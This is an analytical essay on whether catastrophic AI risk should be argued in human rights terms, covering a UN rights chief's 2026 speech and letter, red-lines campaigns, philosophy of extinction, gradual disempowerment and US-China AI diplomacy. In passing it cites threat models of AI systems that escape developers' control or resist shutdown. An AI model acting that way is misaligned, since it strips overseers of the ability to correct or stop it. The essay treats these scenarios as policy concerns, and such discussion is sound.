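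Some of his other suggestions were more casual. He noted that even a bottle of milk has to pass layers of testing and regulation before it reaches a shop, which is a fair reply to people who think any AI regulation is extreme. He also proposed that companies give AI the Universal Declaration of Human Rights "as the task" when they train their models. But loss of control begins when a system does not reliably do what its developers intended, and a better statement of their intentions would not fix that.

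### Campaigners who mixed the vocabularies

Campaigners had begun to mix these vocabularies a year earlier. In September 2025, Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the General Assembly. Its more than 200 prominent signatories, including 10 Nobel laureates, asked governments for an international agreement to prevent "universally unacceptable risks", according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025). That phrase is the language of risk, but the call also lists systematic human rights violations among the dangers. CoinGeek reports that the organisers' examples of possible red lines include mass surveillance and social scoring, as well as the uncontrolled release of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure.

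Within days, the Human Rights Research Center had restated the call in human rights terms. Its *Global Leaders Sound Alarm* (2025) warns that AI could become "a tool for violating human rights on a massive scale". A tool has a user, so this wording covers a government that uses AI to spy on its citizens but not a system that nobody controls.

The Elders took a different approach in a declaration published with AI experts and Nobel laureates in March 2026. *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026) starts from a government's "first responsibility", which is to protect its citizens. This is close to the positive obligation under the right to life, but it doesn't depend on a treaty and would make sense to a minister who dislikes human rights bodies.

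| Text | Main vocabulary | Danger | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Risk, with human rights violations as one danger among several | Surveillance and social scoring as well as dangerous autonomous agents | Binding red lines by the end of 2026 and a body to enforce them |
| Declaration published by The Elders, March 2026 | The state's duty to protect its citizens | Present harms and rapidly growing capabilities | Urgent management of AI by governments |
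| Türk's speech, 7 September 2026 | Risk first, then rights | Systems that escape or resist shutdown | Red lines and independent verification |
| Türk's letter, 14 September 2026 | Rights, risk and future generations | Discrimination and surveillance now, failing infrastructure and irreversible change later | Verification, incident reports, an independent investigator, limits on recursive self-improvement |

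Other campaigners want more than any of these texts ask for. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* records an appeal to halt all work on frontier AI (the most capable models), whereas Türk asked companies to limit one method of development.

### Gains so far

The combination has certainly brought attention, though the press was more interested in the risk than in the rights. Katanich's (2026) Euronews report on the speech, *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’*, had a typical headline. Reuters used almost the same one, *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026), as did Raja (2026), in *UN*, for the Third World Network, which focuses on developing countries. These headlines mention human rights only in Türk's job title. That title probably mattered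 a great deal, since AI researchers had been giving the same warning for years but a UN High Commissioner for Human Rights had not. After the letter, The Tribune mentioned human rights risks in its headline, while UN News mentioned existential risks.

Commitments that resulted from Türk's words are harder to find. On 12 September, between the speech and the letter, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed outside evaluation of AI models, coordination between companies, and cooperation between governments. Global Issues reports that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him. Türk had asked for similar things five days earlier, but the pressure on Amodei came largely from other sources. The Straits Times' *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI* recounts that one of his researchers had resigned that week over fears that AI would escape human control. Fortune (2026) reported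 that AI company employees had already published a letter in July about slowing down and coordinating internationally. The influence that can be documented is Amodei's on Türk, who welcomed the proposal in his own letter and then argued that governments had to act too.

Governments were also responding more to Amodei than to Türk in the days around the letter. Donald Trump and other Republicans opposed a slowdown, and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal a tactic to preserve American technological superiority, according to Newsbeast's *ΟΗΕ*. In a November speech, Türk mentioned that he had written to the companies. AFP's report of the speech includes no reply from them, though they may have answered privately.

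Neither the speech nor the letter changed anyone's legal obligations, and that summer's official measures had other origins. The Next Web reported that fifteen American state attorneys general had demanded that evidence about the Hugging Face break-in be preserved. Fortune reported that the Trump administration had already used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and had made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models. Officials took all these steps before Türk spoke, and none required human rights law.

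Türk began to speak about catastrophe only after the incidents, so his record cannot show what the wording would have achieved without them. The closest test is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, whose organisers combined surveillance with catastrophic dangers ten months before the break-ins and gathered an impressive list of signatories. When Türk addressed the Council a year later, governments had still not agreed on any such red lines, and the call's deadline was less than four months away. This is only one case, and a campaign of this size might need more than a year whatever language it used.

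Türk's wording has helped mostly inside the UN. He told the Council that the relationship between AI and human agency would be a priority for his office in the coming years, which gives his staff a reason to work on loss of control. Diplomats also have a text from a senior official that connects AI agents, water supplies and the right to life. They could use it soon, because governments were bringing their own AI initiatives to the same session of the Council, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026), and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets again in May 2027. A resolution repeating his demand for incident reports and an independent investigator would still be only a recommendation, but it would have the support of governments, which his letter lacks.

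## The case for keeping catastrophic risk in its own terms

After Türk's office broadened "existential risk" to include failing infrastructure, listeners could no longer tell whether it thought humanity might die out. Some people who work on catastrophic AI risk expect similar confusion whenever anyone describes the danger in other terms. They agree that governments must protect life, but they worry that a minister who first hears about AI as a human rights problem will prepare for a different disaster, or a much smaller one.

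### Probability and scale

A human rights lawyer asks whether a government could reasonably have foreseen a threat to life, while a risk analyst asks how likely the threat is and how many people it would kill. The analyst's questions are more useful to a ministry that faces twenty foreseeable threats and has money to deal with five.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people within ten years. The expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 8 billion, or 80 million. If the risk is the same every year, each person has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying this way each year.

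The last figure turns a claim about humanity into one that a single person can make. The teacher in Toronto could say that somebody is exposing her, without her consent, to a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000. Safety regulators already use such figures. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's regulator of risks from work and industry, sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society". The AI risk in the example is ten times that limit, and would meet it only if the ten-year chance of extinction were about 0.1 per cent or less.

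Such a limit rests on the premise that everyone has "unconditional rights to certain levels of protection". HSE would normally rule out an activity above the limit whatever its benefits, and it compares costs with benefits below the limit. A rights claim can therefore include a probability. The figure has no legal force at the UN, and HSE describes it as a guideline that rarely decides a case. Campaigners can still reasonably ask a government why it should accept from an AI company a risk that Britain would not normally accept from a chemical plant.

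The individual's risk can also be misleadingly small. In the invented blackout, each resident's yearly risk of death is only about 1 in 33,000, well within the British limit. HSE has a second test for accidents that kill many people at once. It treats the risk from a single industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The blackout has a yearly chance of about 1 in 500 and would kill thousands of times as many people. HSE warns that this limit may not suit other kinds of hazard. It came from a study of industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after Parliament discussed it.

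Individual risks and expected deaths both leave something out, as a third invented case shows. In it, separate accidents around the world kill 8 million people every year for ten years.

| Invented danger over ten years | Expected deaths | Yearly risk to each person |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent chance of a blackout that kills 300,000 in a country of 20 million | 6,000 | About 1 in 33,000 |
| Separate accidents that are certain to kill 8 million people a year worldwide | 80 million | About 1 in 1,000 |
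| 1 per cent chance that AI kills all 8 billion people | 80 million | About 1 in 1,000 |

The figures for the accidents and the AI catastrophe are the same, but humanity would certainly survive the accidents. An advocate of risk language would say that a diplomat needs to see the whole range of outcomes, including the worst.

Risk language is less precise in practice than the example suggests. Safety engineers have records of past accidents at chemical plants, but there are no records of AI catastrophes. When the evidence is this poor, HSE may give more weight to how bad the consequences would be than to how likely they are. This is close to the lawyers' precautionary argument, and the word "foreseeable" at least does not falsely imply that anyone has measured the risk.

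### What extinction adds to 8 billion deaths

Human rights belong mainly to individuals, so a rights lawyer would treat human extinction as a very large number of deaths. Derek Parfit thought a count of deaths left out most of what was bad about extinction. In *Reasons and Persons* he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite. With a population of 8 billion, the second war kills 80 million more people than the first, so by a count of deaths it is only about 1 per cent worse.

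Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, philosophers who did much to define existential risk, also give great weight to the lost future. Ord wrote in *The Precipice* (2020) that extinction "would destroy our potential", in a passage that Elizabeth Finneron-Burns examines in *‘Humanity’*. Some people share this view for reasons other than future happiness. Parfit described people who care most about science, art and progress towards a just world, and who believe the greatest achievements are still to come.

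Finneron-Burns had earlier defended a view much closer to human rights law. She is a contractualist, which means that she judges an act by whether people could reasonably reject the principles that allow it, and only objections on behalf of individuals count. *What’s wrong with human extinction?* (2017) considers four reasons against extinction:

- millions of people would never be born;
- rational life and civilisation would end;
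- people now alive would suffer pain or death;
- people would suffer psychological trauma.

On this account, only the last two count. An AI system that killed everyone would still cause a terrible wrong, for the same reason that any other mass killing is wrong. People who accept this view will think that right-to-life language covers nearly everything of moral importance, while those who agree with Bostrom will think that it leaves almost all of it out.

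In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (2019), Beard and Kaczmarek objected to Finneron-Burns's assumptions about people who might never exist. In *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, they also argue that we can wrong people who made great sacrifices if we fail to achieve the good they reasonably expected to make possible. A doctor who died developing a vaccine for later generations would have a complaint if we let humanity die out before those generations were born. This gives extinction a victim without relying on the unborn, but Finneron-Burns doubts that it creates a duty to prevent extinction, and no human rights body would accept a complaint from dead people that their work was left unfinished.

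Relying on individual claims creates another difficulty when money is short. Suppose a minister can pay either for an AI safety programme that lowers the ten-year chance of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent, or for treatment that will save 1,000 patients. Across 8 billion people, the programme would prevent 800,000 expected deaths. But it would raise each person's chance of survival by at most 1 in 10,000, while the treatment would save each patient's life. A minister who compares individual claims without adding them up will choose the patients.

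Curran's *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (2022) argues that unless different people's claims are added together, efforts to protect people in the far future from catastrophe usually rest on extremely weak individual claims. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* reaches a similar conclusion, which favors giving the money to a malaria charity.

This is a serious problem for campaigners who ask for a share of the health budget. It matters less when they ask a government to restrain a company, because the teacher in Toronto is then objecting to a danger that someone else is creating, which is a stronger position than asking for help. The strength of her objection is disputed, and Steuwer describes a debate among contractualists over whether to judge such complaints by the risk a person faced beforehand or by what eventually happened to her. On the first view, the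 teacher's complaint is about a small risk, and on the second, if the worst happens, it is about her death.

Diplomats can act before philosophers agree on any of this. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, observes that many people think extinction would be a tragedy but agree less about why. Most measures that would stop an AI system from killing everyone are the same whether the aim is to save 8 billion lives or to save the future as well. The two aims lead to different choices in unusual cases. A sealed refuge for 10,000 people would do nothing for almost everyone alive, and a human rights body would rightly ask who had chosen the 10,000, but someone who cares mainly about humanity's future might make the refuge a top priority.

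The concept of existential risk has its own problems. Bostrom defines it in terms of Earth-originating intelligent life, which could include machines. Finneron-Burns notes that if we define humanity by its abilities rather than its species, it could continue after the last human had died. A reader could infer that replacing people with sufficiently capable AI would be no catastrophe, a conclusion that the right to life rules out.

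Rights also help to explain which futures are worth having. Owen Clifton points out, in an abstract on the Queen's University website, that a dystopia with enough people might contain more total happiness than a utopia. Yet few people would be as keen to preserve the dystopia, and the way it treats its people might explain why when total happiness does not.

### Loss of control without deaths

Finneron-Burns also imagines people who depend so heavily on technology that they lose their intelligence. She suspects many of us would say that humanity had not survived, even though the species had. This outcome would violate nobody's right to life, so a diplomat who had learned to think of AI only in terms of that right would have nothing to object to.

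*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a more likely way for this to happen, one that would not require any AI system to escape or rebel. Governments and markets now serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both need human work. Labour earns about 60 per cent of American national output, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. If AI did nearly all the work, a state could fund itself by taxing AI companies and would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that kept humans in charge would lose business to those that did not.

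Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but have less and less say over the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer afford land, energy or other basic goods because AI systems outbid them. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI use, draws a comparison with oil states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments need little from their citizens' labour. The paper wrongly describes most people in all these countries as living in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia is a better example of relative disempowerment, since many of its citizens live well but have little say in how the country is run.

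*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes such an outcome from ordinary bad government by adding the condition that people must have lost both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. Formal authority might remain. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which elections still take place and elected representatives simply approve what the algorithms recommend.

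The right to political participation in Article 25 of the ICCPR fits that scene better than one might expect. The Human Rights Committee said in a 1996 general comment that elected representatives must "in fact exercise governmental power". A parliament that could not understand or change an AI system's decisions would arguably fail that test, however fair its elections were. But the article covers only public affairs, so it would not help people who lost their influence because companies stopped employing them. China has also not ratified the Covenant.

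The right to self-determination is broader. Under Article 1 of the ICCPR, all peoples may "freely pursue their economic, social and cultural development", which covers most of what Kulveit and colleagues worry about. The United States has ratified the ICCPR, and China has ratified the companion treaty on economic, social and cultural rights, which contains the same article, so both leading AI powers have accepted it. However, the right grew out of the struggle against colonial rule, where it was clear who was oppressing whom, and the Committee does not hear individual complaints about it. A government could also reply that its people gave up control freely and gradually, through their votes and purchases.

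The best answer to that government is that a people must be able to change its mind. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals, reliably achieve them, and reset them later. By this definition, citizens who can no longer reverse a decision have lost control even if they made the decision themselves. A court could interpret self-determination in the same way, though that interpretation would be new.

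Advocates of risk language do not all mean the same thing by loss of control. Chin and colleagues say that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, and that such losses have long been possible. The Scientific Panel's definition, which concerns autonomous systems, is much narrower. A diplomat who heard both accounts might well conclude that the experts' terms also need explaining.

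### When a remedy comes too late

Human rights bodies act mostly after harm has occurred, so their remedies depend on survivors and a government that can still enforce its orders. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on whether the law should treat AI systems as persons, points out that licensing, liability and sanctions all depend on the state's power to compel obedience.

That problem affects every kind of law, including a safety statute that never mentions rights. The law must also apply early enough to prevent harm, and the Human Rights Committee rarely helps people whose danger is not yet imminent, as the nuclear complaints show. Prevention would therefore depend on national regulators, and a technical agreement from security talks between states might give them clearer instructions than the Committee's reading of Article 6.

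A state has a more direct duty when it builds the system itself. Druzin and colleagues argue that the ban on arbitrary killing requires governments to design their own AI systems to respect the right to life. If engineers cannot do that, the government must reconsider whether the programme is compatible with that right. A defence ministry that trained an advanced model would have to answer that question before the model harmed anyone.

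### Rights that favour faster development

Arguing from human rights invites opponents to cite other human rights. The treaty on economic, social and cultural rights recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and requires states to respect the freedom that research needs. An AI company could say that a halt to training denies patients new medicines and stops its scientists from working. A government without advanced AI companies could cite the right to development, which the General Assembly declared in 1986, and object that a global cap would leave its people dependent on foreign systems.

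The forgone medicines and growth are real losses under a risk framing too, since an economist would also count them. A rights framing arguably protects life more strongly, because states may limit the other rights involved for the general welfare but may not suspend the right to life.

The UN committee that interprets the right to science also treats caution as part of that right. In a 2020 general comment, it told states to act against unacceptable harm even when the science is uncertain, and it counted "serious and effectively irreversible" harm as unacceptable. This passage covers science in general, so it is easier to apply to AI than the Human Rights Committee's remarks about the environment. The committee also said that precaution should not prevent beneficial progress, and a company's lawyers would surely cite that statement.

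Human rights law has long allowed states to restrict one person's freedom to protect others. Alexander and Simon cite quarantine, involuntary commitment and pre-trial detention, and emphasise that these measures are reversible. Their reasoning about AI persons applies more easily to a company, which can resume a paused training run if the danger turns out to be exaggerated, although it may lose a great deal of money and its lead over competitors.

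### Inspectors, thresholds and halts

The most practical objection to putting catastrophic risk in terms of rights is that diplomats may be left with a principle and no policy. Verification is the easiest demand to express this way, because human rights treaties already provide for inspections of another kind. Under a 2002 protocol to the UN Convention against Torture, a UN body can visit places of detention in any state that has joined. Inspectors of AI models would need very different skills and would usually be visiting private companies, but governments have already accepted the principle that outsiders may inspect before anyone complains.

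Capability thresholds are harder to derive from human rights. Druzin and colleagues describe a 2024 California bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, that would have made developers assess whether their largest models were "reasonably capable" of causing or enabling critical harm. The bill covered only models whose training used more than a specified amount of computing power and cost more than $100 million. No lawyer could derive either figure from the right to life. Campaigners for the right to water have the same problem with the safe level of lead in drinking water, and they take that figure from health scientists. AI campaigners could do the same, provided that AI researchers agree on a figure.

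A halt to training is the hardest demand to express in human rights terms, though human rights officials have come close. In 2021 Türk's predecessor, Michelle Bachelet, called for a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that seriously endanger human rights, until adequate safeguards were in place. The Council of Europe's AI convention also requires states to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban", in a clause that Druzin and colleagues cite. But that clause is about "certain uses" of AI, and Bachelet was talking about finished products. A model could escape during training and do damage before anyone had sold or used it.

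Campaigners who start from risk find a halt easier to justify. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Safety regulators have banned substances for similar reasons. According to the Health and Safety Executive, Britain prohibited the manufacture and use of the carcinogen 2-naphthylamine because exposure was so hard to control and the effects were so severe.

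A government could defend a halt in human rights terms too, but it would have to show that no milder measure would protect people well enough. It would have a strong case if it had already tried licensing and outside testing, and its inspectors reported that they could not tell whether the next model would stay under control. That case would depend almost entirely on the inspectors' findings.

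## Which governments and organisations the translation wins or loses

An AI company will not admit inspectors, or stop a training run on their advice, unless a government makes it. Campaigners describe the danger in terms of human rights or future generations partly to win over governments and the organisations that governments listen to. The evidence that this works is patchy so far. Rights organisations and developing countries have something to gain from the new wording, the United States and China mostly don't use it, and reproductive rights groups have reasons to be wary of it.

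### Rights organisations

In May 2023 more than 350 AI professionals, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Eliza Campbell and Michael Kleinman of Amnesty International replied in an opinion piece for Al Jazeera. They saw a "brutal double irony" in the statement, because the people warning about the end of civilisation were building the technology and already had the power to make it less harmful. They wanted the companies to carry out human rights due diligence and consult marginalised communities, and they told rights organisations to learn more about AI themselves.

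Campbell and Kleinman objected to who was giving the warning about extinction and to what those people had failed to do. They did not call extinction impossible, and they wrote that due diligence had to start "before it's too late". Their objection could also be made against Türk when he cites "industry insiders" as his authority for existential risk.

The Institute for Human Rights and Business, a think tank, was more receptive. Its *Existential risk or tool for inclusive prosperity?* (2023) begins with uncontrolled advances in AI, which some scientists rank with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. It criticises governments and companies for largely ignoring the human rights framework in their plans for AI, and recommends existing UN standards as a starting point. But the harms it then names are disinformation, bias, lost privacy and lost jobs, and it does not explain how those standards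 would stop an AI system from escaping.

Both pieces are more than three years old, and the larger groups have since put most of their effort into other AI issues. In August 2025 Amnesty published *Breaking Up with Big Tech*, a briefing on the market power of five American companies. In April 2025 Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic argued in *A Hazard to Human Rights* that autonomous weapons would violate the right to life and other rights. Access Now, which defends digital rights, had joined Amnesty and Human Rights Watch in 2021 in calling for a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance. In June 2026 the Association for Progressive Communications published *Joint statement; AI-accelerated warfare must stop* on its website, in which organisations and individuals condemned the use of AI in military targeting.

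These organisations do not object to bans, and they will discuss military AI as a matter of life and death, but none of these campaigns is about a commercial system escaping its developer's control. Asking who gave five companies the authority to take such risks would probably be a better way to win Amnesty's support than presenting an estimate of the chance of extinction. Smaller groups may need less persuading, since more than 60 organisations and experts have already backed a moratorium on frontier AI.

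### Whether extinction talk distracts from present harms

Many critics of the industry make a stronger claim than Campbell and Kleinman did. They argue that attention is limited, so time spent on extinction is taken from people whom a biased algorithm has refused a loan or a job. If they are right, a rights organisation that adopts the language of catastrophe harms the people it exists to help.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient analysis afterwards. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. If attention worked as the critics say,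 the catastrophic headlines should have made people less worried about immediate harms such as bias.

Headlines about catastrophic AI risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them much more.

This is good evidence about newspaper readers, at least in the United States and Britain, where the participants lived according to DIZH, a digital research programme of Zurich's universities. It is much weaker evidence about institutions. A person can worry about two dangers at once, but a foundation that gives its grant to one group cannot give the same money to another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes the same distinction, accepting that the experiments weigh against distraction in individuals but leaving open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.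 It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Hoes herself was careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

Coverage of Türk's September speech slightly supports the critics, since nearly all the headlines were about existential risk. But without that phrase, many editors might not have run the story.

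Critics also say that the warnings help companies attract investment, because a product that could end the world must be powerful. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this argument into steps and disputes each one. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear, rather than the fear causing the investment. Even if the fear did attract investment, that would not necessarily stop anyone from dealing with present harms. The paper concedes that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from those harms. Its case rests on reasoning rather than measurement, but critics would still need to show that the warnings actually shifted money or attention.

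Campaigners have a more practical reason to talk about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships and mental health. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and cannot see themselves in a story about extinction. The sample is fairly small, and the researchers work for campaign and policy groups with an interest in finding messages that work. The study also compared near harms with distant ones, so it does not show whether rights language works better than risk language, since a near harm such as a hospital losing power can be described in either.

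### Developing countries

No resolution on AI can pass the Human Rights Council without support from developing countries. States from Africa, Asia and the Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean hold 34 of its 47 seats.

Diplomats from developing countries tend to discuss AI and human rights as a question of who gets the benefits. In September 2024 Omar Zniber, the Moroccan ambassador and then president of the Human Rights Council, held a discussion on AI under the heading of the digital divide. According to the unofficial transcript in Digital Watch's *UN Human Rights Council*, he warned that AI could worsen discrimination, displace jobs and create new forms of inequality. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, head of the UN's telecommunications agency, told the same meeting that 2.6 billion people were still offline and that none of the top 100 computing centres capable of training large AI models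 was in a developing country.

More than 140 governments had shown the same priorities two months earlier in New York, when they co-sponsored a Chinese resolution in the General Assembly on helping poorer countries build their AI capacity.

These governments also suspect that rich countries will write rules that preserve their own lead, and China has made use of this suspicion. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, with the theme "AI for All" and a stated purpose that includes preventing Western technology companies from monopolising AI. *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, reports that membership grew from 29 to 37 countries, mostly in the Global South. But joining is weak evidence of distrust, since Kazakhstan is also a member of Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims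 to secure AI supply chains, and Singapore works with both China and the United States.

Not everyone who campaigns for these countries seems put off by talk of existential risk. When Raja reported Türk's speech for the Third World Network, he repeated the warning about humanity without objection. Much of the rest of his article covers the speech's other complaints, including tariffs on countries already burdened by debt, unfair tax rules, and the UN's 2030 development goals, where only 36 per cent of targets are making progress. In that context, AI reads as one more case of a few rich people making decisions for everyone else. However, Raja quotes no government, so his article cannot show how any would vote.

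Rights language gives campaigners more to offer a minister whose country has no AI company. Besides promising her a lower chance of disaster in return for supporting limits on machines that other people own, they can support her claims to information about serious incidents, inspector training for her own staff, and access to safe systems. But in a resolution on AI and the right to life, these claims could easily draw attention away from catastrophic risk. Negotiators on the Declaration on Future Generations put its one promise about the risks of technology in a sentence mostly about digital divides and technology transfer.

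### The United States

The Trump administration has cut almost all ties with the Human Rights Council. Trump ordered an end to American participation in February 2025, and that November his officials did not attend the Council's review of the United States. The administration is unlikely to give a fair hearing to a claim about the right to life that comes from Geneva, however well lawyers argue it.

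But the United States has been no more receptive when the UN has used the language of risk. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. In February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Panel can only inform governments, so the United States apparently objected to the UN having any role at all, and changing the vocabulary would not address that objection.

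Trump also dismissed the danger itself for most of September 2026. According to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), he told reporters on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and compared the fear of AI to what he calls the climate change and Russia hoaxes. He said he would rather not work with China on AI, "because we're leading by a lot".

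Eight weeks later, after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump sounded different. He announced that the two of them would set up "joint guardrails" and said of super intelligence, his name for AI, that "it may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. By then the United States had suffered a growing number of technology outages, Trump had replaced his cyber director, and voters from both parties had shown that they disliked unlimited data-centre building. Any of these could have changed his position, but there is no sign that an argument about human rights or future generations did. He still opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

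The American audience also includes Congress. VOA quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member, who wants lawmakers to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She reached that position without the UN's vocabulary. Rights language may be more persuasive to a later administration that wants to return to the Council, but that is a guess.

### China

China uses the language of human rights, but its version puts subsistence and development first. Since 2017 it has sponsored Human Rights Council resolutions on how development contributes to human rights. It fights hard against human rights language used against it. In October 2022 the Council voted 19 to 17 against debating a report by the High Commissioner's office on abuses in Xinjiang, and several African and Asian members voted with Beijing. The same coalition would probably oppose a campaign that accused China of violating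 the right to life by failing to regulate its AI companies.

Chinese leaders already talk about keeping AI under human control, so campaigners can raise loss of control with them without translating it into the language of human rights or future generations. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The foreign minister, Wang Yi, had said much the same in October. According to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026), he also called for globally applicable rules that serve "common prosperity" and "common security". A campaigner can quote Xi to a Chinese diplomat and then ask how anyone would check that AI remains under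 human control.

China also says that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, repeated this on 28 September and asked for a "fair and equitable" system. This makes China easier to approach in Geneva than the United States. But "fair" here includes access to technology, and two Chinese ministries protested when the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips in November. The state press had already treated Anthropic's call for a slower pace as a plan to preserve the American lead. A human rights argument for slowing down would raise the same suspicion if it came mainly from Western groups.

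### The words the two governments chose

In late September, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments published short accounts of a new dialogue on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
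| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Other agreement | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |

The two versions are nearly identical apart from the name, and both use the language of risk. The passages do not mention human rights, the right to life or future generations. Less than two weeks earlier, Türk had asked states to govern frontier AI on a basis "grounded in international human rights law", in the letter quoted in Arab News' *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI in face of ‘unprecedented risks’* (2026).

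The setting of the US-China AI channel also suggests a focus on security. The two governments announced it alongside faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, suggested that the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control, and cyber and biological weapons capabilities that reach non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. These topics cover most of what is meant by catastrophic AI risk.

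So the two countries that host most frontier developers will discuss the danger with each other plainly as risk. This is the best evidence for keeping catastrophic risk in its own terms, but it consists of only a few sentences. Diplomats often choose the blandest phrase that both sides can sign, and "risks and benefits" could cover a biased hiring tool as easily as an escaped system. The wording also shows only what each government will say to its main rival. China, for example, talks about fairness and development when it addresses the rest of the world.

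The November talks went a little further. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that this had "nothing to do with competition" between the two countries. VOA found no written statement of the agreement. Rights organisations have asked for human control over weapons since 2012, usually citing the right to life and the laws of war. The two presidents have now endorsed a much weaker version of that demand without using the campaigners' reasons.

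### Claims for the unborn

Opponents of abortion also use the phrase "right to life", in politics and in diplomacy. The National Right to Life Committee is an American organisation that campaigns against abortion. In 2020 more than 30 governments signed the Geneva Consensus Declaration, which affirms that every human being has a right to life and denies that there is an international right to abortion. The United States left in 2021 and rejoined in January 2025.

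Reproductive rights groups therefore have reason to worry about proposals to strengthen the right to life, even when the proposals are about AI. The term "future generations" may worry them more, because if a person who will not be conceived until 2060 has rights today, an opponent of abortion can ask why a fetus that exists now has none.

Governments faced part of this question in 1957, while drafting the ICCPR, when five countries proposed protecting life from the moment of conception. The proposal lost by 31 votes to 20, with 17 abstentions. The Human Rights Committee did not extend the right to life to the unborn in its 2018 general comment either. It told states to provide safe, legal and effective access to abortion where the pregnant woman or girl's life or health is at risk, or where carrying the pregnancy to term would cause her substantial pain or suffering, especially after rape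 or incest or when the pregnancy is not viable.

An AI campaigner who cites this comment should therefore have little trouble with reproductive rights groups. Governments that oppose abortion are more likely to object, and some of them dislike the comment because of this passage. Citing only the treaty will make those governments more comfortable and reproductive rights groups less so.

The Maastricht Principles define future generations as those that do not yet exist, which excludes a fetus in the womb today. They also reject any right of an embryo or fetus to be born, any duty to give birth, and any reading that interferes with decisions about pregnancy or abortion. The underlying idea is that future people's rights depend on their being born, so we owe decent conditions to whoever comes to exist but have no duty to bring anyone into existence.

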